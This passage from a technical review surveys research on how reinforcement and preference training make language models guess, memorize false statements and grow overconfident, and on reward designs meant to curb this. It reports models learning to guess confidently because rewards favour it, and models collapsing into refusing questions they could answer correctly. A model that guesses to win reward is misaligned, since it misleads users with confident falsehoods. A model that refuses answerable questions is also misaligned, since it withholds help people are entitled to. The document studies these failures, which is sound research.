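FSPO also leaves most of the incentive to guess in place. The chain gets the same score whether it ends with an answer or with "I don't know", but an answer with probability $p$ of being right adds $p$ to the reward on average, while abstaining adds nothing. A wrong guess lowers the reward only if it also appears in the chain and the checker catches it there. In a chain of ten sentences, that lowers the reward by 0.1, and a right guess in the chain raises it by 0.1, so guessing would still raise the expected reward whenever $p$ is above about 8%.

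## What else in the training could produce false beliefs or overconfidence?

Training can also teach a model something false, or make it surer of a wrong answer it would have given anyway. The incentive to guess doesn't explain either effect. Researchers have traced such effects to rewarding everything in a response that reaches the correct answer, to a step in the GRPO formula, and to the preference training that most chat models also go through.

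### False statements in rewarded responses

An outcome reward also reinforces false statements made on the way to a right answer, as in the Mount Everest example. *ContextRL* (2026) gives another example, in which a model chose the right option in a physics question about pairs of magnets, although its chain of thought had mistaken two south poles facing each other for a north and a south pole that attract.

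Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether such mistakes stay in the model. They trained their six open models with GRPO on 3,609 factual questions from each of two sets, with eight responses per question, and saved eight copies of each model during training. The sets were TriviaQA and QuALITY, which asks about stories and articles. The models trained on the QuALITY texts first, then had to answer the questions from memory.

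For each question that drew both right and wrong responses, the researchers picked one of the right responses at random. GPT-4.1-mini then found a false statement in that response's chain of thought and wrote a multiple-choice question with the statement as one of four options. For the Mount Everest response, the question would be where the mountain is, with Arizona among the options. Each saved copy of the model answered the question.

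The memorization score of a false statement $h$ is how often the model picks it after the update that rewarded it, minus how often it did so just before:

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} a(M_j,h) \;-\; a(M_t,h)$$

Here $t$ is the step at which the model wrote the statement, $T$ is the last step, $M_j$ is the model at step $j$, and $a$ is 1 if $M_j$ picks the false option and 0 otherwise. If a model avoided the false option before the update and picked it in three of the five copies saved afterwards, the score is 0.6, or 60 points.

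A model might also drift towards its own false statements because training makes it more certain in general. To test this, Atmakuru and Goyal scored false statements from 1,000 questions not used for training, and statements from responses with a wrong final answer, which the update makes less probable. In another version of the test, they replaced one of the other options with "None of the above". The table gives the average change over the six models, in percentage points. Most of the averages for wrong responses and for "None of the above" were calculated from the results for each model.

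| Origin of the false statement | Picks it, QuALITY | Picks it, TriviaQA | Picks "None of the above", QuALITY | Picks "None of the above", TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response with a right answer | +5.7 | +4.0 | −8.2 | −6.3 |
| Question not used in training | +0.5 | −0.1 | +1.1 | −1.2 |
| Response with a wrong answer | −0.2 | −2.0 | +10.4 | +5.5 |

Across both sets, recall of the rewarded false statements rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for statements from the unused questions. The rise was between 3 and 7 points for every model on both sets. The models also chose "None of the above" 7.23 points less often. This is the test's closest measure of abstention, though choosing that option means rejecting the listed answers, not admitting ignorance. The results were nearly the same with PPO, and a second pass through the training questions didn't make the effect wear off.

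The bottom row is the best evidence that the reward is responsible, since those statements came from the same training and differ mainly in the direction of the update. But it also complicates the conclusion, because GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, so a false claim that appears equally often in right and wrong responses gets no net reinforcement. In *Thinking to Recall*, chains with a false fact led to right answers less often than chains without one, so outcome rewards may suppress more false statements than they reinforce. However, the rise after right answers was more than four times the fall after wrong ones. Measuring the net effect would require comparing how many false statements a model writes before and after training.

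### Retracted statements and hard questions

On TriviaQA, the models memorized false statements that they had withdrawn in the same chain of thought almost exactly as strongly as those they let stand. The difference was 0.08 points and not statistically significant for any model. This makes sense because the update raises the probability of each token given the text before it, so it makes "Mount Everest is in Arizona" more probable regardless of what follows. It also makes the retraction more probable, but a multiple-choice question doesn't give the model a chance to repeat it. In ordinary use, a model that has learned both may withdraw the claim again before it answers, so retracted statements probably do less harm than the similar scores suggest.

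Memorization was generally strongest for questions that the model rarely got right. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that GRPO's scaling may be the reason. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of $G$ responses, $k$ of them right, as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Dividing by it gives each right response an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. With eight responses, this is 2.65 if one is right and 0.38 if seven are, so a false statement in the only right response is reinforced about seven times as strongly as one in a response that is among seven right ones. This is useful in mathematics, where a rare right answer may contain a method worth learning, but a hard factual question has no method to learn, and the rare right answer may be a lucky guess surrounded by false statements.

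### What the multiple-choice test can and can't show

Even before the update, the models chose the false statement about 74% of the time on QuALITY and 40% on TriviaQA, compared with 25% for random choice. On QuALITY, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the other options without seeing the story, and a manual check never found the true answer among them. The QuALITY scores therefore can't show that a model prefers a falsehood to the truth, only which falsehood it prefers.

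The researchers checked 200 TriviaQA questions and found the true answer among the options in 39. During training, the number of those 39 questions on which the model picked the true answer fell from 27 to 15, and the number on which it picked its own false statement rose from 8 to 14. This is the study's most worrying result, but it comes from very few questions.

Choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. To get closer to what the model would write unprompted, the researchers measured the probability that it would write the false statement when given the question. After the update, this probability rose sharply, but only for the rewarded statements. This supports the multiple-choice result but doesn't show how often a user would see the false statement.

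If this mechanism matters in practice, a model's new false beliefs should concentrate on subjects where its developer used outcome rewards for factual questions, and they should match claims in its own training responses. A model trained only on mathematics and code should pick up few. Atmakuru and Goyal note that developers use outcome rewards on knowledge-heavy data, but the largest model in their study has 30 billion parameters. Testing a frontier model would require its training responses and the copies of the model saved during training, which outsiders don't have.

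### How GRPO can reward exaggerated probabilities

When the reward is 1 or 0, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes how much each question counts but can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division does more damage when the reward depends on a probability that the model outputs.

Researchers trained models to predict events that depend partly on chance. The model states a probability, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. As with the Brier score, the model does best on average by stating the true probability. The researchers compared GRPO with PPO and with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. Unlike GRPO, RLOO doesn't then divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.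 They also tested GRPO without this division.

In the first experiment, a minimal artificial model had to learn how often each of 20 categories of event occurred, with each rate fixed between 0 and 100%. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether lowering the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given trait of the cell. The outcomes came from laboratory experiments.

| Training method | ECE, artificial events | AUROC, artificial events | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
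|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

With ordinary GRPO, the artificial model ended up predicting 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below. Accuracy was about the same for all four methods because it depends only on which side of 50% the prediction falls. A developer who tracked accuracy alone would not have noticed the overconfidence.

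A group of four responses shows where the bias comes from. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the responses state 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. To keep the numbers simple, the reward here is the negative Brier score, for which Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias.

| Stated probability | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average advantage, no division | Average advantage, with division |
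|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.36 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | **+0.015** | −0.03 |
| 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.025 | **+0.38** |

Without dividing by the standard deviation, the true probability of 70% has the highest average advantage and 90% has the lowest. With the division, 90% has the highest. The four rewards have a standard deviation of 0.057 when the event happens and 0.168 when it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers magnifies the small gain from saying 90% when the event happens about three times as much as the large loss when it doesn't, so the loss no longer outweighs the gain.

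The update then makes high numbers more common, which widens the difference between the two standard deviations and strengthens the bias. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The update then favors the higher number on average whenever the event is more likely than not, however exaggerated that number is.

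*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, includes a proof that the division leaves the best stated probability unchanged only if the rewards are equally spread out for every possible outcome. *AlphaBet* drops the division, and so does *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which rewards models with a Brier score.

This mechanism would push probabilities towards 0 and 100%, but only in models whose reward scores a stated probability and whose training includes the division. It therefore can't explain overconfidence in a model trained only to get answers right. DeepSeek's reasoning rewards for R1, for example, covered accuracy and format. But a developer who tries to repair overconfidence by rewarding good probabilities could make it worse. Bereket and Leskovec showed the effect in a model with 4 billion parameters, and there is no comparable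 test of a frontier model. The effect is also easy to avoid, since removing the division was enough to prevent it.

### Confident errors from preference training

Overconfidence may also come from the training that turns a pretrained model into a chat model. Pretrained models are generally well calibrated when researchers measure confidence by the probabilities the models assign to words. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), several earlier studies found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences make this calibration much worse.

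Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared how often pretrained and chat models made confident errors on 22,267 short factual questions. They counted an error as confident if the model gave the tokens of its answer an average probability (a geometric mean) of at least 95%. Across five pairs of pretrained and chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the pretrained models made confident errors on 0.2 to 0.5% of questions and the chat models on 2.5 to 9.3%. Within each pair, the chat model's rate was 10 to 35 times the pretrained model's.

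The most useful evidence comes from Tülu 3 8B, the open model with a saved copy after each training stage. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Stage completed | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
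| Outcome-reward training | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

Preference training added the most confident errors, 46% of the total increase. Supervised fine-tuning added 25% and outcome rewards 29%. At every stage, most of the newly confident answers were right, so part of the increase in confident errors came with a larger increase in confident correct answers. But confident answers also became less reliable, which hurts anyone who uses the 95% threshold to decide which answers to trust.

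Huang and colleagues use the mathematics of DPO to explain the role of preference training in overconfidence. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the probabilities of the better and the worse response in a pair grows, and no gap is large enough to make the gradient zero. If a pair concerns a fact the model doesn't know, the model can still reduce the loss by becoming more certain. The argument is sound but limited, because the gradient shrinks as the gap widens and real training stops after a limited time.

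Their own experiment suggests that the effect builds slowly. A Mistral chat model made 1,615 confident errors before further DPO training, 1,630 after one pass through the data, and 2,409 after eight. Capping the gap in DPO removed 35% of the errors after eight passes but only 2% after one. The theorem may therefore describe excessive preference training better than ordinary preference training.

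### How reliable the chat-model result is

Several figures in *The Alignment Paradox* are inconsistent. The chat version of Qwen3-8B makes 1,768 confident errors in the main results but 924 in a test of prompt formats. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls after post-training in the main results, from 52.3% to 41.6%, but rises on both datasets in the breakdown by dataset. The direction of the main finding is the same throughout, but the exact multiples are not very reliable.

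Huang and colleagues also attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' parameters. But when they removed the chat formatting from the prompt, between half and 85% of the increase disappeared in the three models they tested. The pretrained models were also given two worked examples that the chat models in this test were not. What remains is still 4 to 14 times the pretrained rate, so training matters, but the format of the conversation matters at least as much. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a related finding that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

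The measure also uses token probabilities, which *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) treats separately from stated confidence. Huang and colleagues asked for short, direct answers, so their results don't show what happens after a long chain of thought.

### How far it weakens the case against outcome rewards

In the Tülu results, about 70% of the increase in confident errors came before the outcome-reward stage. Comparing only the first and last copies would therefore attribute to outcome rewards a change that mostly came from earlier training. The same problem could affect Yao and colleagues' results, since most of their pairs used a pretrained model for comparison. Two of the five pairs that Huang and colleagues compared have the reverse problem. Their chat models belong to the Qwen3 family, which *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) notes also went through GRPO, so those pairs can't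 separate the effects of preference training from those of outcome rewards.

But preference training can't account for everything either. In Tülu, outcome rewards raised the number of confident errors by another 37% after preference training. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) similarly reports that as a small mathematics model was trained with GRPO, a substantial fraction of its wrong answers became much more probable than they had been in the starting model. Such errors could be one reason DeepMath-Zero repeated a single mistaken idea in Yao and colleagues' study.

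*Know When You're Wrong* comes closest to a fair comparison of GRPO and DPO, since it trains Qwen3-4B on the same data with each. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better after GRPO (AUROC 0.809) than after DPO (0.785). Both runs started from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so neither shows the effect on a model without that training.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards on three small models. The reward that counts only correctness left the models the most overconfident. It may have created the overconfidence, or it may have failed to remove overconfidence left by earlier training. The second explanation fits better with the finding that reasoning models usually state their confidence more accurately than chat models do.

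If preference training is a major cause, a chat model with no reasoning training should already be overconfident, and more preference training should make it worse. This explanation also has the best support from a frontier model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites OpenAI's finding that instruction tuning and preference training hurt calibration even when accuracy improved. That finding was about GPT-4, which came out more than a year before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so outcome-reward reasoning training probably didn't cause the drop in calibration. Only the developer of a current frontier model can test whether outcome rewards add to the problem, because the test needs a copy of the model from each stage of training.

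## Does penalising wrong answers more than abstentions reduce hallucination?

If outcome rewards teach models to guess, changing the reward alone should make them stop. Several groups have tested this by rewarding an abstention more than a wrong answer. Errors usually fell sharply, mostly because the models abstained where they had guessed wrongly before. The models also gave fewer right answers than models trained with ordinary outcome rewards, and in some runs they stopped answering altogether.

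### The same training with a penalty

Wei, Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test in *TruthRL* (2026, first published in September 2025). They used GRPO to train two chat models on factual questions from the CRAG dataset. A right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. For comparison, they trained the same models with 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. This is equivalent to an ordinary outcome reward, because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group of responses and rescales them.

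The table averages results over CRAG and three question sets that the models had not trained on. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 32 / 53 / 15 | 37 / 63 / 0 | 31 / 21 / 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 38 / 54 / 8 | 52 / 48 / 0 | 44 / 19 / 37 |
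| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 23 / 61 / 16 | 29 / 71 / 1 | 19 / 13 / 69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 39 / 47 / 15 | 48 / 50 / 2 | 38 / 15 / 48 |

As the incentive explanation predicts, the outcome reward almost eliminated abstention and the penalty brought it back. Before training, Llama abstained more often when the researchers took a majority vote over more samples, but after outcome-reward training it hardly ever abstained, however many samples they took.

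Compared with the outcome reward, the penalty reduced right answers by 6 to 10 per 100 questions and wrong answers by 29 to 58. Without documents, the Llama model trained with the penalty abstained on 49 more questions per 100 than the one trained with the outcome reward, giving 43 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer right ones. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have removed about 18 right answers, so the model abstained more often on questions it was likely to get wrong.

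Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama on CRAG with documents. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores $r$, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above $(1+r)/2$. The first row of the table is the outcome reward.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
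|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

If the incentive explanation is right, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 should remove answers with a 50–75% chance of being correct. The model gave 9.7 fewer answers per 100 questions after this change, and correct answers made up about 63% of that drop. They made up 17% of the drop for the step from −1 to −0.5, also within the predicted range, but only 13% for the step from −0.5 to 0, below the predicted 25–50%. The agreement is only rough because these are differences between separately trained models, but it is better evidence for the explanation than the fall in errors alone.

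The researchers conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. They scored the models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, the same rule they had used as the training reward. But if each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 for abstaining would score about 52 and the one trained with 0 about 49.

The penalty helped larger models less. With documents, it cut Llama-3.3-70B's average share of wrong answers from 29% to 21%, with almost no change in right answers.

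### Can one model follow several penalties?

A fixed penalty teaches a model only one confidence threshold for answering. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single model to follow whatever confidence target is stated in the prompt, a practice Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. At a target $t$, the penalty for a wrong answer is $t/(1-t)$.

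A previous method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used the same reward, and its models behaved the same way at every target. He and colleagues attribute this to GRPO dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with two right and six wrong responses, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 when there is no penalty. With a 90% target the penalty is 9, so the rewards are 1 and −9, with a mean of −6.5 and a standard deviation of 4.33, and the advantages are the same. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and these were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group from 8 to 16 responses didn't solve the problem.

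The researchers therefore dropped the division. But then the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times as large at a 90% target as at 50%, and a few such questions can dominate the training. To prevent this, they multiplied all rewards at a given target $t$ by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a right answer at a 90% target scores 0.1 and a wrong one scores −0.9. Both rewards shrink by the same factor, so the model should still answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

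They trained Qwen3-4B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from their pretrained versions on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions about supplied paragraphs. Some of these questions came without the paragraphs needed to answer them. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the 4B model's abstention rate, averaged over eight tests, rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with TruthRL's reward, Explicit Risk Thresholding or the plain outcome reward hardly changed.

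So one model can follow several targets, although 81% is still short of 90%. The training also barely reduced the models' ability to answer correctly. With the target set to 0, which tells the model to answer regardless, the 30B model got 52.4% right on average, against 52.3% after plain outcome-reward training. The 4B model got 46.6%, against 47.1%. The TruthRL results lack this check, which separates right answers that a model withholds from right answers it can no longer give. The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences mean little.

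### How a model comes to abstain on everything

A penalty can also push a model into abstaining on every question. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, and a model has a 90% chance of being right on 30 questions and a 20% chance on another 70. Answering everything scores 24 on the first set and −42 on the second, on average, for a total of −18. Abstaining on everything scores 0, which is better, but the best policy is to answer only the 30 and score 24.

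The model doesn't have a separate switch for each question. The same parameters influence whether it answers any of them, so the losses on the 70 hard questions also make it less willing to answer the 30 easy ones. Each question contributes to this change in proportion to

$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[(1+k)\,p - k - \beta\,(v - v_0)\bigr]$$

where $a$ is the probability that the model attempts the question, $p$ its chance of being right and $k$ the penalty for a wrong answer. The part $(1+k)p-k$ is the expected reward for answering. The last term comes from the KL penalty, which many developers add to keep a model close to its starting version. Its strength is $\beta$, and $v$ and $v_0$ are the log-odds of attempting the question now and at the start.

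The factor $a(1-a)$ causes the problem. It is 0.25 when the model attempts half the questions, about 0.01 when it attempts 1% and about 0.0001 when it attempts 0.01%. A model that almost never answers almost never receives the reward for a right answer, so training has little signal to work with. The pull back towards the starting version shrinks by the same factor. The average reward per question still climbs from −0.18 towards 0, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

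In the researchers' analysis, a model collapses into abstaining on every question only if answering everything loses points on average, questions share a limited internal signal for the decision, and the model itself chooses whether to abstain during training. The collapse is a failure only if the model could have done better, because abstaining on everything would be the best response to the reward for a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

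Che and colleagues show that penalising wrong answers can make a model refuse questions it could answer correctly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of trivia questions where answering everything would lose points, and forced the first token to be a choice between answering and refusing. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of attempting 500 separate questions that it could answer reliably fell from about 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When forced to answer, it still got 94–97% right. In a control that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the probability stayed at 100%. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped attempting the questions just as quickly, kept refusing for about 6,000 updates, and then began answering many of them again.

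The experiment was designed to produce a collapse, but results from a different setting fit the first condition well. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, varying the reward for abstaining. Before training, when the models could not abstain, Granite-3.3-2B answered 47% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-4B answered 68%.

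| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumps from 7% to 78% once the threshold passes its own accuracy of 47%. Qwen's accuracy is above every threshold in the table, and its abstention rate shows no such jump. The test had only about 100 questions, but Granite's jump is far too large to be chance.

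GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards in a group, which probably makes it easier for a model to collapse into abstaining. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division magnifies even a small difference in reward. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a search agent 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. The agent learned to abstain 99.9% of the time, while a version with no reward for abstaining got 49% of the questions right. An unreliable checker can also cause this collapse. When Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a rule-based one, Llama abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right.

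Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL otherwise avoided collapse because its training questions may not have met the first condition. That explanation is incomplete. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B gave 17 more wrong answers than right ones per 100 CRAG questions when it had no documents, so answering everything would have lost points. After training, it still answered about a third of the questions, and nearly three-quarters of those answers were right.

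They fix this by removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence, and users see only answers whose confidence is above a threshold. The reward combines a Brier score for the confidence with a larger reward for a right answer. In the 1.5B model, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, the researchers read the confidence from the model's hidden state with a trained probe, so they haven't shown that the fix works when a model states its confidence in words.

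### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

Another remedy is to reward abstention only on questions the model can't answer. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates which questions these are during training, using the group of responses that GRPO already samples. If at least one response is right, the question counts as known, so right answers earn 1 and abstentions and wrong answers earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

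They also split training into two stages, because early groups often contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which push the model towards what they call the "abstention trap". In the first stage, half the questions use a plain outcome reward. In the second, all use the new reward. When the whole first stage used the outcome reward, the model stopped abstaining and never relearned to, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

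The table shows right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for Llama-3.1-8B models trained on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. BioASQ is a biomedical test that was not part of the training.

| Training | Natural Questions | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 / 55 / 6 | 56 / 44 / 0 |
| Outcome reward | 56 / 44 / 0 | 66 / 34 / 0 |
| TruthRL's reward | 35 / 12 / 54 | 39 / 4 / 57 |
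| KARL | 43 / 17 / 41 | 58 / 10 / 33 |

Gao and colleagues' claim that KARL reduces hallucination without sacrificing accuracy is true compared with the untrained model, but KARL gave 14 fewer right answers per 100 Natural Questions than outcome-reward training did. KARL keeps more right answers than TruthRL's reward partly because it tolerates more guessing. If the other seven responses in a group of eight all attempt an answer, KARL's reward before GRPO's scaling favours answering when the chance of being right is above about 20%, compared with 50% for TruthRL's. KARL's lead over TruthRL's reward also depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, right answers minus wrong answers came to 7 with TruthRL's reward and 2 with KARL.

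Zhang and colleagues use a similar idea for search agents, models that look things up over several steps before they answer. They first measure how often the model gets each training question right, $\hat p$, and then reward abstention with $1-\hat p^{\gamma}$. The exponent $\gamma$, which they call "courage", sets how strongly the reward favours answering. With $\gamma=0.2$, abstaining on a question that the model gets right 30% of the time gives a reward of 0.21, so answering is still worthwhile. The reward also falls if the model abstains more often than expected.

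The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, already fine-tuned on search examples from a stronger model, and three sets of questions that require several facts. Compared with training that gave no reward for abstaining, the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. The agent gave about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. A fixed reward of 0.4 for abstaining raised the share of attempted answers that were right to 70.8% but lowered accuracy to 46.9%.

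### Subjects absent from training

Models generally became more cautious on new subjects too, sometimes excessively. After TruthRL's Llama model was trained only on factual questions, its right answers on GSM8K's mathematics problems rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. But when Gao and colleagues trained Llama with TruthRL's reward on Natural Questions, its right answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, fell from 64% to 53%. With KARL they fell only to 62.5%. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the model trained with TruthRL's reward got 72% of answers right and 10% wrong, while the model trained with an outcome reward got 82% right and 18% wrong. The outcome-reward model scores higher on that test even if each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one.

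The benefit of confidence-target training depends heavily on the training questions. The 30B version of the confidence-target model fell short of its targets by an average of only 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro's science questions, but by 36.8 points on SimpleQA Verified, almost the same as after plain outcome-reward training (37.2). It was trained on mathematics and questions with missing paragraphs, so it was trained to detect flaws in a calculation and gaps in a text, but not gaps in its own memory.

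The model abstained more on SimpleQA Verified, but the answers it still gave seem hardly more reliable. He and colleagues also score each right answer $1-t$ and each wrong answer $-t$, and average this over all targets. On this measure the model improved from −0.31 with the outcome reward to −0.13, still below the 0 it would have scored by abstaining from every question.

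## Can a reasoning model be trained to state how likely it is to be right?

Rewards for abstaining teach a model only to decide whether its chance of being right is above a single threshold. A stated confidence is more useful, because a doctor and a quiz player can apply different thresholds to the same number. Several groups have trained small models to state their confidence by including a score for it in the reward, alongside the reward for the answer. The models' stated confidence became much more accurate on questions like those in training, and somewhat more accurate on others.

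### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence $c$ and an outcome into a penalty. It is proper if a model with probability $p$ of being right gets the lowest average penalty by stating $p$.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. One penalizes the gap between confidence and outcome, which is $1-c$ for a right answer and $c$ for a wrong one. The average penalty is $p + c(1-2p)$. For $p = 0.7$ this is $0.7 - 0.4c$, which is lowest at $c = 1$, so the rule would teach a model to report 100% when its true chance of being right is 70%.

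The Brier score's average penalty is $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$, where $p$ is the model's probability of being right and $c$ is its stated confidence. This is lowest when $c = p$. With $p = 0.7$, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

The Brier score doesn't work as the only reward, however. If a model states its true probability of being right, $p$, its expected penalty is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the answer is certain to be wrong as well as when it is certain to be right. A model can therefore avoid any penalty by answering nonsense with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with only this reward, and its accuracy fell to zero.

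### Adding correctness to the score

Their main method adds the Brier score to the ordinary outcome reward. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

and its average is

$$p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

For a given answer, a model does best by stating $c = p$, which earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For example, a candidate with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, while one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

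This reward doesn't discourage guessing. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average by answering and stating 10%, which is more than zero. The overall error rate may therefore not fall, and the low number protects users only if they see it and act on it.

Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, leaving out the division by the standard deviation that can exaggerate probabilities. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which come with paragraphs to read, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. In two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. The researchers also trained OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA. Results on "unfamiliar" tests are averages over five or six question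 sets that the model had not trained on.

| Model and training questions | Reward | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Outcome | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | Outcome and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | No training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
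| | Outcome | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | Outcome and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | No training | 16.4% | 0.79 | 47.8% | 0.48 |
| | Outcome | 61.7% | 0.38 | 50.8% | 0.48 |
| | Outcome and Brier | 61.3% | 0.09 | 49.3% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | No training | 61.1% | 0.34 | 62.8% | 0.28 |
| | Outcome | 62.7% | 0.36 | 65.5% | 0.29 |
| | Outcome and Brier | 61.8% | 0.23 | 65.6% | 0.17 |

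The added score lowered accuracy by less than a point on familiar questions and changed it by about two points in either direction on unfamiliar ones. Higher accuracy therefore can't explain the lower calibration error. For the Qwen2.5 model trained on HotpotQA, the AUROC also rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so its confidence went from useless to moderately informative. Calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at about 0.2. On those questions, the model also gave contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 100%.

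The outcome-trained Qwen2.5 model seems to have stated nearly 100% confidence in everything, since its accuracy and ECE add up to 1.00 on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. It looks worse calibrated than the reasoning models that Yoon and Zeng tested, but its chains of thought averaged only 92 tokens on HotpotQA, which left little room for the alternatives and backtracking that are associated with better-calibrated confidence. It also never stated a confidence during training, and the researchers had to append a sentence to get one.

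The Brier score reward helped more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. When the outcome-trained model wrote the same analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the model trained with the Brier score skipped the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the outcome-trained model's 0.34.

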